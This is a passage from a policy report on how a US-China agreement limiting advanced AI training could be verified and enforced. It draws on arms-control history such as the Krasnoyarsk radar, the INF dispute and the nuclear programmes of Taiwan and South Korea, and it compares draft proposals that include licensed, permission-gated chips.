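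Technology might make the duty harder to ignore. Finke mentions proposals under which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. A departing state could not then carry on with the chips it had. But each government would worry that the other might withhold its keys during an unrelated crisis, which might also stop hospital and bank software running on the same chips. The two sides might accept such keys at a few designated training sites but probably not everywhere, so a state could leave and train on its other chips.

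A third idea is to make a departing state give back what it gained as a member. In resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to require the return of their material and equipment from a buyer that left or broke its inspection agreement. This would have had limited effect on North Korea, which built its plutonium reactor itself and never received the two power reactors it was promised. A similar rule in an AI agreement would also have limited effect, because a state could return imported chips but keep the models it had trained on them and what its engineers had learned.

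As with a chip embargo, suppliers would do better to rent out computing power than to sell chips. A party could also place a deposit with a neutral bank, which it would lose if it left the treaty without an accepted reason. Either arrangement would work without the departing state's cooperation. The deposit would have to be very large, though. A million chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, and a government willing to spend that much on hardware would not stay in the treaty to save a few hundred million.

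The injured party would benefit most from a right to suspend part of the agreement and keep the rest. If one side exceeded a cap, the other could exceed it by the same amount while both continued to declare their training runs and admit inspectors. The opposite happened in New START's last years, when the limits remained but the inspections and data exchanges had stopped. Two countries racing to train larger models would need the inspections more, because without them each would have to guess how far ahead the other was.

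## Acting before the violation has paid off

An injured state can suspend or leave a treaty only after it has noticed a violation and decided what to do, and by then the violator may already have what it wanted. To prevent that, the parties have to detect the violation, reach a finding and make a response take effect before the violator secures its gain. If those steps take D, F and R days, and the violator needs S days, the condition is

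D + F + R < S.

A response that comes after a violation has paid off may still deter. A state that expects a heavy penalty next year has a reason not to cheat today, unless what it gains by cheating would protect it from punishment. For instance, a state that has finished a nuclear bomb is much harder to punish than one still working on it.

### Timely detection of nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have used a version of this test since the 1970s. The standard inspection agreement for NPT members makes the IAEA responsible for "timely detection" if a state diverts enough material for a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) describes how an advisory group put numbers on this standard in 1977. The numbers depend on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn its material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The estimates assume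 the state has already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

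The conversion times come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, and the goals from its 2001 edition. Inspectors use the goals to decide how often to visit. The agency can accept longer intervals in a state where it has wider rights of access and has concluded that nothing is hidden.

For metal, the goal is longer than the conversion time. If inspectors came every 30 days on fixed dates, a state that began the day after a visit and needed ten days would finish 19 days before the next one. Cochran thinks the short conversion time is realistic, because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also thinks even a month is far too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The state would have its parts before the IAEA's staff could write their report or the Board could send it to the Security Council.

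The system works better for states that are further from a weapon. Cochran cites an American study estimating that a state could build a small plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel in four to six months and have its first ten kilograms about a week after starting it up. Nearly all the warning time therefore comes during construction. The 2015 Iran deal kept Iran further from a weapon by limiting its uranium enrichment level and the size of its stockpile. Podvig and Woolf say that US-Russian treaties can normally withstand a significant violation and still leave time for an adequate response. Negotiators can therefore meet the condition by increasing S as well as by speeding up the other steps.

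### How long past disputes took

The next table gives the length of six disputes in months. The length is a range where only the year is available for one or both events.

| Dispute | First activity to accusation | Accusation to finding | Finding to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet anthrax leak, 1979 | 9–20 | 137–148, to Yeltsin's admission | 4, to an agreement on mutual visits |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Start not dated | 1–23, to an American compliance report | 57–68, to the Soviet promise to dismantle it |
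| North Korean plutonium | Start not dated | 2, to the IAEA Board's finding | 9–20, to the deal that froze the programme |
| Russian 9M729 missile | Start not dated | 48–59, from the public accusation to the American declaration of material breach | 8, to the end of the INF Treaty |
| Syrian sarin attack, April 2017 | Less than 1 | 7, to the joint investigators' report | 42, to the loss of Syria's OPCW vote |
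| Iranian enrichment above the limits, from 2019 | 1–8 | 67, to the European notice to the Security Council | 1, to the return of UN sanctions |

The first row understates how long the Soviet violation lasted, because the weapons programme had been running for years before the leak. Syria lost its vote for failing to declare weapons used in other attacks that spring, not for the attack listed in the table.

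The delay came at different steps in different cases. Investigators blamed Syria within seven months, but no international body imposed a penalty for another three and a half years. With Iran, almost all the time passed before the formal notice. The snapback procedure could have restored sanctions in as little as 45 days, but the European governments negotiated for more than five years before they used it. A shorter procedure would have made little difference, because they were in no hurry to escalate the dispute.

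Some delays also did little harm. Washington argued about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years, but Podvig and Woolf consider its military importance questionable, because it was unsuitable for directing missile defences and could not have contributed meaningfully to defending Soviet territory. The radar also shows that prompt detection does not deter by itself. According to Koch and colleagues, Americans had thought such a radar very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect one. The Soviet Union built it anyway, expecting a response it could accept.

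### How quickly AI changes

Since 2023, Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has produced similar estimates. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, had roughly the overall ability of an American model from the previous December and the cyber ability of one from February. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months. All these comparisons use released models, so the gap between unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

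The INF dispute took between 56 and 67 months from the public accusation to the end of the treaty. If it took 61 months, near the middle of that range, it lasted

61 ÷ 7 ≈ 8.7

times as long as the average American lead, or almost nine leads. Even at the largest gap on record, it would have lasted more than four.

Developers also release models at much shorter intervals than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and by early July 2026 CAISI had tested three newer versions of Opus. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. If that pace became general, a seven-month lead would mean as much progress as 14 months used to, and each month of delay would put the injured side further behind than it did before.

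How long a hidden run takes depends mostly on how many chips the violator has. The earlier example needed 87 days on 40,000 chips. A violator with fewer chips could train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for improved hardware and methods. A government might accept that waste to stay hidden, but a run would normally take between a few days and nine months.

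### Where speed hurts and where it helps

The Soviet Union could dismantle a radar while inspectors watched. A violator of an AI agreement could also delete a trained model in front of inspectors, but nobody could show that it had not kept a copy. The model is a file, and at two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Once the training run has finished, the other side can punish the violator or catch up, but it cannot reverse the violation.

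How much early enforcement matters depends on how long the violator's lead would last. If a large lead proved decisive, as Daley allows it might, no late response would be adequate. Leads have so far been short. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best freely downloadable models have trailed closed ones by four months on average, though its *Data Insights* gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber skills. If leads keep fading at this rate, a hidden training run would put the violator ahead by months, and a later penalty could still make it regret the attempt. But followers have been able to use and study the leaders' released models. They couldn't do that with a secret model, so its lead might last longer.

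An AI treaty's rules would also become outdated faster than a nuclear treaty's. The AI equivalent of a conversion time is how long the chips at a site would need to reach the treaty's limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, 40,000 of the chips in the earlier example would need about 72 days. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If a 40,000-chip site grew at that rate, its conversion time would fall to 36 days after seven months and 18 days after 14 months, so monthly inspections would be too slow in less than a year.

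The treaty could avoid this by setting the inspection interval as a fraction of the conversion time. If the interval were a third of that time, inspectors would check a site with 40,000 chips every 24 days, one with 140,000 every week, and one with a million every day.

Frequent checks of a data centre are practical because much of the work is automatic. Meters can record power use continuously, so the secretariat could notice a hidden run within days.

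New sites give much more warning. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large AI data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days. Epoch AI's estimates of opening dates assume that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which would usually give an outside observer about five months to ask questions. The warning can be shorter, since Finke mentions a frontier site that took only about four months to build. Watching construction also doesn't help with sites that are already running, where an operator can switch from serving customers to training in a day.

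Sanctions also don't need to last as long when a violation gains only a short lead. If a hidden training run puts the violator seven months ahead, an embargo of a year or two could outweigh that gain.

### Four ways to act sooner

Standing inspectors would be the simplest improvement. They would live near the largest sites, with visas, equipment and security clearances already approved, so the secretariat could follow up an alarm the next day. A false alarm would lead to little more than a wasted visit, although inspectors would learn more about a site the more often they visited.

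A second possibility is a pause while the parties examine the case. The host would stop the suspicious work for a fixed time without admitting anything. A developer can save a model partway through training and resume later, so an honest one would lose time but not its work. A company serving customers would lose more. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping 40,000 chips for ten days costs

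40,000 × 240 × $2 = $19.2 million.

A pause is worth ordering if the value of stopping a real violation, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds the cost of the pause to an honest host, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is false. In the earlier example of 200 data centres, about 27 per cent of first alarms were real, so stopping a violation would have to be worth at least 2.7 times the cost of a pause, or about $52 million. Governments that feared a secret frontier model would probably value stopping it at far more than that. But with about 70 false alarms a year, automatic pauses would cost honest operators more than $1.3 billion a year, so the parties should order a pause only after a second check or a refusal of access.

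Rivals could also misuse pauses. Six ten-day pauses in a year would delay the leading developer by 60 days, more than a quarter of a seven-month lead. The treaty could discourage this by making the accuser stop an equal amount of its own computing, or pay compensation if the alarm was false.

A treaty could set a deadline for the host to show that its work is lawful, and presume a violation if it does not. This would stop a host from gaining time by denying everything, as Russia did over its missile. But an innocent host may be unable to prove its innocence, as Iraq was unable to prove that it had disarmed. An honest AI company might be unable to explain its work without exposing customers' data, and a government might be hiding a lawful intelligence project. Missing the deadline should therefore lead to a pause or a closer inspection, and severe penalties should wait for a finding.

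Automatic responses reduce R to almost nothing and leave no time for other interests to interfere. They are also the most dangerous if the alarm is wrong, because nobody reviews it first. Koch and colleagues recommend identifying likely violations and possible responses in advance, which would allow a quick response that isn't automatic. A reasonable compromise would be to automate only responses that the parties can undo within days, such as suspending rented computing, and to trigger them only when the host has refused access or ignored a pause.

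### One undeclared run

Suppose a host begins an undeclared run on 40,000 chips on 1 March 2027. The run needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and will finish in 87 days. The agreement includes all four procedures, and the host refuses to cooperate.

| Date | Event | Share of run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The run begins | 0% |
| 4 March | Power readings show training on chips that the host had listed as serving customers; the secretariat asks for an explanation | 3% |
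| 6 March | Standing inspectors reach the site, and the host refuses to let them test the chips | 6% |
| 16 March | The ten-day deadline for access passes, and the host must pause the work | 17% |
| 19 March | The meters show no pause, so rented computing and chip deliveries stop automatically | 21% |
| 15 April | An independent panel publishes a finding | 52% |
| 12 May | The run passes 10²⁶ operations | 83% |
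| 27 May | The run finishes | 100% |

The response begins on day 18, well before the violator has its model. But it doesn't stop the run, because the host already has the chips. The other side does gain time. If it began a matching run on 19 March with 40,000 chips, it would finish on 14 June, 18 days after the violator. With 60,000 chips, it would finish on 16 May, before the violator.

Older procedures would have done worse. Under the snapback timetable, a complaint filed on 4 March could have brought sanctions back on 18 April at the earliest, with 55 per cent of the run complete. Investigators who took seven months, as they did in Syria, would have reported in October. A dispute as long as the one over the INF Treaty would have ended in April 2032.

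If the alarm had been false, an honest host could have admitted the inspectors on 6 March, they could have tested a sample of chips within a few days, and no pause would have followed. Among hosts that had broken no rule, the procedure would be hard only on those with something else to hide.

The rules also have a gap. Until 12 May in this timeline, the host could claim that it planned to stop just short of 10²⁶ operations and had no run to declare. If the agreement required hosts to report training above a tenth of the limit, the host could use this excuse for only about a week, until 8 March. But the secretariat would then receive many more reports of ordinary commercial work.

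With a million chips, the same run would take three and a half days, and none of these procedures would get inspectors there before it finished. For sites that large, the parties would need inspectors inside before any work began, or a rule that kept the chips in separate clusters, each too small to finish a run quickly. Joining the clusters would require rewiring the building, which would take time and which inspectors could see.

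## What successful enforcement had in common

Some violators returned to their obligations, or repaired what they had done, at least partly because others pressed them to. This comparison counts those cases as successful enforcement. It excludes cases in which the violator collapsed or lost a war, so Germany's disarmament after 1945 doesn't count as a late success for the Treaty of Versailles. It includes two countries that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons before they had one, and some violations so minor that nobody wanted to punish them.

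### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could defend two small sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. American negotiators worried that a state might respect this limit for years and then quickly build a nationwide defense. It could make interceptors and launchers in secret, but the large radars that track incoming warheads took five to seven years to build, and satellites could see them.

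The treaty therefore let each side build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. The United States had also wanted the right to approve large radars built for other purposes, or at least advance notice of them. The Soviet Union refused, so either side could put a satellite-tracking radar anywhere.

In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings eventually stood 270 feet tall. Analysts thought work had begun in 1981 or 1982, so the United States had missed it for a year or more.

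Moscow said the radar was for tracking satellites and that nobody could judge its legality until it was working. But it faced the horizon and could not scan the space directly overhead. Katayev (1986), a Soviet official, conceded in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. The Soviets probably chose the site to save money, because the lawful site at Norilsk was in the far north, on permafrost. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two former Soviet experts who wrote that the economic argument had decided the matter. Pentagon officials suspected that the Soviet military had chosen the site to help guide interceptors.

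American diplomats complained within months, and from 1985 ministers and leaders discussed the radar directly. Moscow retreated slowly. It offered to stop work if the United States stopped modernizing its own radars in Greenland and England, which Moscow also called illegal. *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987) proposed further fallback positions to the Soviet leadership. The last was to dismantle the radar's equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. Soviet officials publicly made a similar offer in July 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That September the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international space centre.

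Washington rejected all these offers because it had decided what an adequate repair would be. In September 1988, Nitze and Timbie's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* gave Secretary of State George Shultz two tests for a repair. The site must no longer be able to provide early warning, and whatever remained there must not shorten the time needed to build another radar. The Soviet Union would have to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them, but it might be allowed to keep the power supply and other support structures. If it had removed only the electronics, it could have resumed work with years of construction already done.

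The United States was firmer in demanding the radar's demolition than in threatening consequences. As Koch and colleagues recount, President Reagan said in March 1987 that compliance was "an essential prerequisite" for future arms agreements, then signed the INF Treaty nine months later. In August 1988 Washington said it could not conclude START, the treaty on strategic weapons, while the radar existed. By 1990, after Moscow had given way, it privately required only reasonable progress on the demolition. It never declared a material breach and imposed no penalty specifically for the radar. Washington probably gave up little by holding up START, because the treaty was not ready to sign until 1991.

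Construction stopped in October 1988. In a letter to President George H. W. Bush in September 1989, Gorbachev dropped his conditions and agreed to take the radar down. A month later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament that the station had openly violated the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. American officials saw no evidence of demolition until May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). By February 1993, the taller building was down from 19 storeys to five. Washington had by then agreed in principle that Russia could turn the remains into a furniture factory, though Russia does not seem to have carried out the plan.

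### American persistence or Gorbachev

Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American persistence and the rest to Gorbachev's arrival. The dates suggest that neither was enough. The United States pressed Gorbachev's predecessors for well over a year without success, and Gorbachev then kept the radar for four and a half years, although he wanted better relations with the West.

Most likely, his priorities made a concession possible and American persistence determined its size. If Washington had accepted the offer to remove the equipment, the buildings would have stayed. But a Soviet leader with no interest in START or in cutting military spending would have had little reason to offer anything. The radar was also fairly easy to give up, since its military value was doubtful and the Soviet Union had probably put it there to save money.

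Moscow still had to find a tolerable way to back down. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said that Krasnoyarsk had become "very much a matter of 'face'". Shevardnadze presented the admission as proof of a new honesty in foreign policy and said the leadership had taken four years to learn the truth about the station. Koch and colleagues don't believe this, partly because he had signed the 1987 proposals himself. The admission also helped Moscow in a practical way. Reagan had used the violation to argue for American missile defences, and the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that this argument was now gone.

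### South Korea and Taiwan

The United States had much more influence over two of its allies. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, authorized a nuclear weapons programme in late 1974, after an American decision to withdraw 20,000 troops made him doubt that the United States would defend South Korea. He needed a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and a French company was ready to sell him one. Buying the plant would not itself have broken the NPT, which South Korea ratified in April 1975, so the United States was trying to prevent a violation.

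Washington worked with the two other suppliers that mattered, Canada and France (Burr 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*). Canada was selling South Korea a reactor and shared the American concern. France would accept cancelling its sale if its company recovered its costs, which Lodal and Elliott put at about $4 million in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*.

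In October 1975, South Korea was still refusing to cancel its reprocessing plant. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, suspected "an element of bluff" in the refusal and recommended warning the country that going ahead would cost it $249 million in American credits for a reactor. As a fallback, they suggested a moratorium of several years, which would give Park "a face-saving way to back down". They disagreed with other officials about whether to approach the prime minister first, so that Park could reverse the decision without direct involvement.

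Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, think reassurance mattered more than threats. After North Korean troops killed two American soldiers in August 1976, the United States responded with warships and daily bomber flights, which was more than Park had expected. His programme was also going badly, and the CIA reported that the warhead team of about fifty scientists and technicians had made little progress. Missile work resumed in 1977, but in June 1978 the agency found no evidence that South Korea was designing a nuclear weapon.

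Taiwan gave in to American pressure more than once. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes confrontations in three successive years. In September 1976 Taiwan promised to stop all reprocessing-related work. A few months later an inspector found an exit from a research reactor's fuel pond that the IAEA was not monitoring. Washington demanded changes to the whole research programme, and Taiwan suspended the reactor and closed a laboratory that could have produced small amounts of plutonium. In 1978 American experts found signs of secret uranium enrichment. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he again promised to comply.

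Taiwan later broke its promises. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, defected to the United States. Cheung reports in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that Chang's intelligence led Washington to press Taiwan into closing the programme. American officials found another installation for handling radioactive material and made Taiwan dismantle it and shut the reactor.

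Most of this pressure was private, which made it easier for Taiwan to give way. When the reactor stopped in 1977, only a few people at the institute knew that "routine maintenance" was a cover story. Taiwan had to show its corrective steps to the Americans but not to the public. Secrecy may also have made it easier for Taiwanese scientists to resume weapons work, since neither the public nor most of their colleagues knew what their leaders had promised.

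### Libya's bargain

Libya was a member of the NPT when it bought centrifuges from the Khan network. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached Britain about giving up their illegal weapons programmes. British and American officials negotiated with them in secret for nine months. The seizure of centrifuge parts from the cargo ship *BBC China* that October made it harder for Libya to hold anything back. Libya announced its decision on 19 December. The following month, American aircraft flew centrifuge parts and weapons documents to Tennessee.

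The IAEA's Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004, but it reported the case to the Security Council for information only and praised Libya's cooperation. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programme. Others pointed out that Libya had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s, and had already handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The timing fits both explanations. Libya was also giving up a programme that had made slow progress, with much of its equipment still in crates.

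Libya's disarmament was incomplete because its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had hidden some chemical weapons. Rebels overthrew and killed him in 2011 with the help of NATO air strikes, and the new government declared the hidden weapons. North Korean officials have since cited Qaddafi's fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons, so other governments may find it harder to persuade a country to accept a similar bargain.

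### Violations that members chose to manage

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members until April 2007 to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension of five years. The United States, Russia and Libya all missed the extended deadline of April 2012. In December 2011 the other members had voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the work continue. They required the three to set completion dates, report regularly and accept visits, but did not call them violators. Libya destroyed the last of its mustard gas in early 2014, Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years late. The other members could safely wait because inspectors were watching the destruction, and none of the three governments was trying to keep the stocks it had declared.

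In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. Some of the uranium was enriched to 77 per cent, close to weapons grade, but the experiments produced only about 200 milligrams. Inspectors also established that the scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. That November the IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but didn't find non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. South Korea let inspectors in and corrected its records.

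Critics saw favouritism towards South Korea, an American ally, because Washington was then demanding that the Board refer Iran to the Security Council for hiding its nuclear work. South Korea's case involved far less nuclear material, and its government cooperated more. But the IAEA's statute makes no exception for small breaches, so the Board was using political judgement.

### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions that may help enforcement succeed.

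| Case | Physical evidence | What the violator wanted | Main enforcers | Visible repair | How it avoided humiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | Radar seen by satellite | START and better relations | United States | Demolition | Claimed a new honesty |
| South Korea, 1970s | Plant contract; weapons aim inferred | Reactor credits and protection | United States, with Canada and France | Cancelled purchase | Private talks |
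| Taiwan | Unmonitored exit; secret laboratory | Protection and nuclear supplies | United States | Closed reactor and laboratories | Secrecy and a cover story |
| Libya | Seized centrifuge parts | An end to sanctions | United States and Britain | Equipment flown out | Announced it as its own choice |
| Late chemical destruction | Declared stocks | Good standing; little direct leverage | All members | Destruction under inspection | New dates without a finding |
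| South Korea, 2004 | Its own disclosure and inspectors' samples | Good standing and nuclear trade | The IAEA's Board | Access and corrected records | Concern without a finding |

Enforcement also often failed despite strong evidence, as it did after inspectors caught North Korea hiding plutonium and traced sarin to Syria's government. Having a single enforcer didn't guarantee success either. The United States acted largely alone over Pakistan's bomb and Russia's missile, and failed both times. Nor did success require a single enforcer, since the overdue destruction of chemical weapons was completed under a treaty with nearly 190 members.

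Enforcement failed more often because nobody had leverage they were willing to use than because others couldn't see a violation being corrected. Russia no longer wanted the INF Treaty, and the OPCW had nothing that Syria's government needed. The United States had leverage over Pakistan but wanted its help in Afghanistan more. In Iraq, the problem was that the government destroyed weapons without letting anyone verify it.

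The United States also treated the violator differently in the two disputes. It demanded that Moscow demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Moscow publicly admitted the violation after agreeing to do so. In the INF Treaty dispute, the United States seems to have wanted the admission first.

Enforcement that meets all five conditions may still correct only part of a violation. The removal of Syria's declared chemical stockpile came close to meeting them all, but Syria kept using chlorine as a weapon.

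Six successes cannot prove that any of these conditions caused the outcome. Visible repair is almost part of the definition of success, so it was bound to appear in every case. A government that gives in usually describes its decision as dignified, so it is easy to find afterwards a way in which it avoided humiliation.

A condition could also appear in all six successes by coincidence. If each of the five conditions is present in half of all disputes, whatever their outcome, and the conditions are independent, a particular condition has a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in all six successes. The chance that at least one of the five does so is about 8 per cent. If strong evidence is present in 80 per cent of disputes, it has a 26 per cent chance of appearing in all six successes even if it makes no difference to the outcome.

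How much the violator valued what it gave up may explain more than any of the five. The radar had doubtful military use, Park's scientists were struggling, Libya had barely begun to use its centrifuges, and the chemical stocks were obsolete. South Korea gave up nothing of military value in 2004. North Korea and Syria, by contrast, thought their governments' survival was at stake. Taiwan is a partial exception. It had a strong reason to want a bomb and kept returning to the work, but it also depended on the United States for its defence.

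### What the reference agreement could copy

The rule on radars worked because radars are large and the rule restricted where they stood and which way they faced. It was weakest where it depended on a radar's purpose, and Moscow used the exemption for tracking satellites as its defence. If a US-China agreement exempted chips used to serve customers, either government could make a similar excuse. The two governments could instead treat any cluster of more than, say, 10,000 advanced chips at an unlisted site as a violation, whatever the chips were doing. Inspectors could then prove a breach by finding and testing the hardware. To prove a hidden training run at a listed site, inspectors would still need evidence of what the chips had computed.

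To have leverage, each side needs something the other still wants. Gorbachev, for example, wanted START, which had not yet been signed. Washington and Beijing could negotiate their AI agreement in stages, so that breaking the first stage would put the second at risk. But as the INF Treaty shows, a government may quickly drop such a link when the next agreement is ready to sign. To make that harder, the two governments could specify in the first stage exactly what a violator must repair before the second can begin.

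An agreement between two governments would have the fewest possible enforcers. America's allies were not much impressed by its warnings about the Krasnoyarsk radar, but Washington did not need their votes. The disadvantage is that if either government lost interest in the other's violation, nobody else would have the right to pursue it.

Repair would be much harder than it was at Krasnoyarsk, because nobody can show that a violator has deleted every copy of a model. Nitze and Timbie's second test, about restoring lost time, suggests a partial substitute. The hidden run in the earlier example used 40,000 chips for 87 days, or about 3.5 million chip-days. The violator could give up the same amount of computing by switching off 100,000 chips for 35 days while the other side watched the power meters. Extending the shutdown to 70 days would make it punitive rather than restorative. The violator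 would still have the model, so this would be a poor remedy if the model itself were dangerous.

The agreement could also let a violator comply without a public confession. For the first ten days after an alarm, a government could file a corrected declaration confidentially if it immediately stopped the run and let inspectors in. It could blame a company or a local official, much as Shevardnadze blamed the Soviet military, but it would remain legally responsible for correcting the violation. Taiwan's repeated promises are a good reason to allow this only once and to keep inspecting afterwards.

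Pressure like that on Taiwan and South Korea could work on a smaller country that hosts large data centres. If the country relied on the United States for chips and protection, the United States could probably get inspectors into a suspicious site faster than a vote would. But a protector will not always want to use that influence. The United States had its own reason to stop a Taiwanese bomb, which would have endangered its new relationship with Beijing. It would have no such reason if the country were hosting a secret training run for an American company.

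Neither the United States nor China has a patron that could press it in this way, so Krasnoyarsk is the closest precedent for a dispute between them. In that case, the Soviet Union took six years to give up a radar it could do without. A government that had secretly trained the world's most capable model would find that model much harder to give up.

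## How proposed AI agreements would be enforced

Researchers have published several plans for limiting advanced AI, though no government has adopted one. The most complete is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty in 15 articles by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until somebody knows how to do it safely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, proposes a "pause button" that would work largely through the chips themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage. Daley's proposal, on which the US-China reference agreement is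 based, is the mildest.

| Proposal | Who finds a violation | Who responds, and how | How fast | If a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Resident inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | The United States and China jointly; otherwise any member, with measures up to force | Five days to answer a complaint; access 24 hours after both agree | A year's notice, during which it gives up its large chip clusters |
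| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Auditors who check supply chains and chip logs | Chips refuse to run; regulators seize chips and fine owners | At once if the chips refuse; later for fines | Its chips stop when their licences run out |
| Daley | A joint secretariat | Both governments, with extra inspections and then suspended market access | "Rapid", with no fixed times | No provision |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each state's intelligence agencies | Rival states, by sabotage | As soon as they can | No treaty to leave |

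### The draft treaty, article by article

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ in the earlier training example. Runs above 10²² need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. Article V requires every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared building. Under Article II, an unauthorized run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose.

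The draft has strong provisions for detecting violations. The treaty's technical body would give the US and Chinese governments everything it learned, unfiltered. Article X voids secrecy contracts that would silence whistleblowers, and requires members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. A government that punished a whistleblower would be violating the treaty.

Acting on what they learned would be harder. Under Article XI of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The accuser can then ask for a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it unanimously. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under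 that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours.

The Council apparently also needs unanimity to find a violation. It could then order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. It could take these steps against a third country, but not against the United States or China without the accused government's consent.

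Article XII lets any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions and visa bans. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China could veto criticism of its own strike on a data centre, even if the evidence for the strike was poor.

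A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice under Article XV. During that year it must destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines or send them abroad to sites the Council approves. If it obeyed, it could not race ahead with the chips it already had, as it could under Finke's four-month notice period. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and built bombs despite the penalties. If a state leaves and starts a dangerous project, they again rely on Article XII.

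### Chips that need permission to run

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their approach to income tax. A tax office can pursue people who haven't paid, but it collects more easily if employers withhold the tax from wages. Seizing illegal chips is like pursuing unpaid tax, while the equivalent of withholding would be to build chips that won't exceed a set amount of computation, connect only to a fixed group of other chips, or stop working without a valid licence.

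Scher and colleagues mention a version of licensing in which several parties must keep approving every new chip. Arms control has no precedent for this, and rivals have never given each other that kind of control. The nearest comparison is between allies who, around 1960, required a British and an American officer to turn separate keys before American Thor missiles in Britain could be launched.

A typical design would work like this:

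1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity into each chip, along with codes for recognizing the licensing parties' digital signatures.
2. The owner requests a licence. Each party that agrees signs a short file naming the chip and the number of operations it may perform.
3. The chip checks the signatures itself, so it doesn't need an internet connection. It also rejects any licence it has used before.
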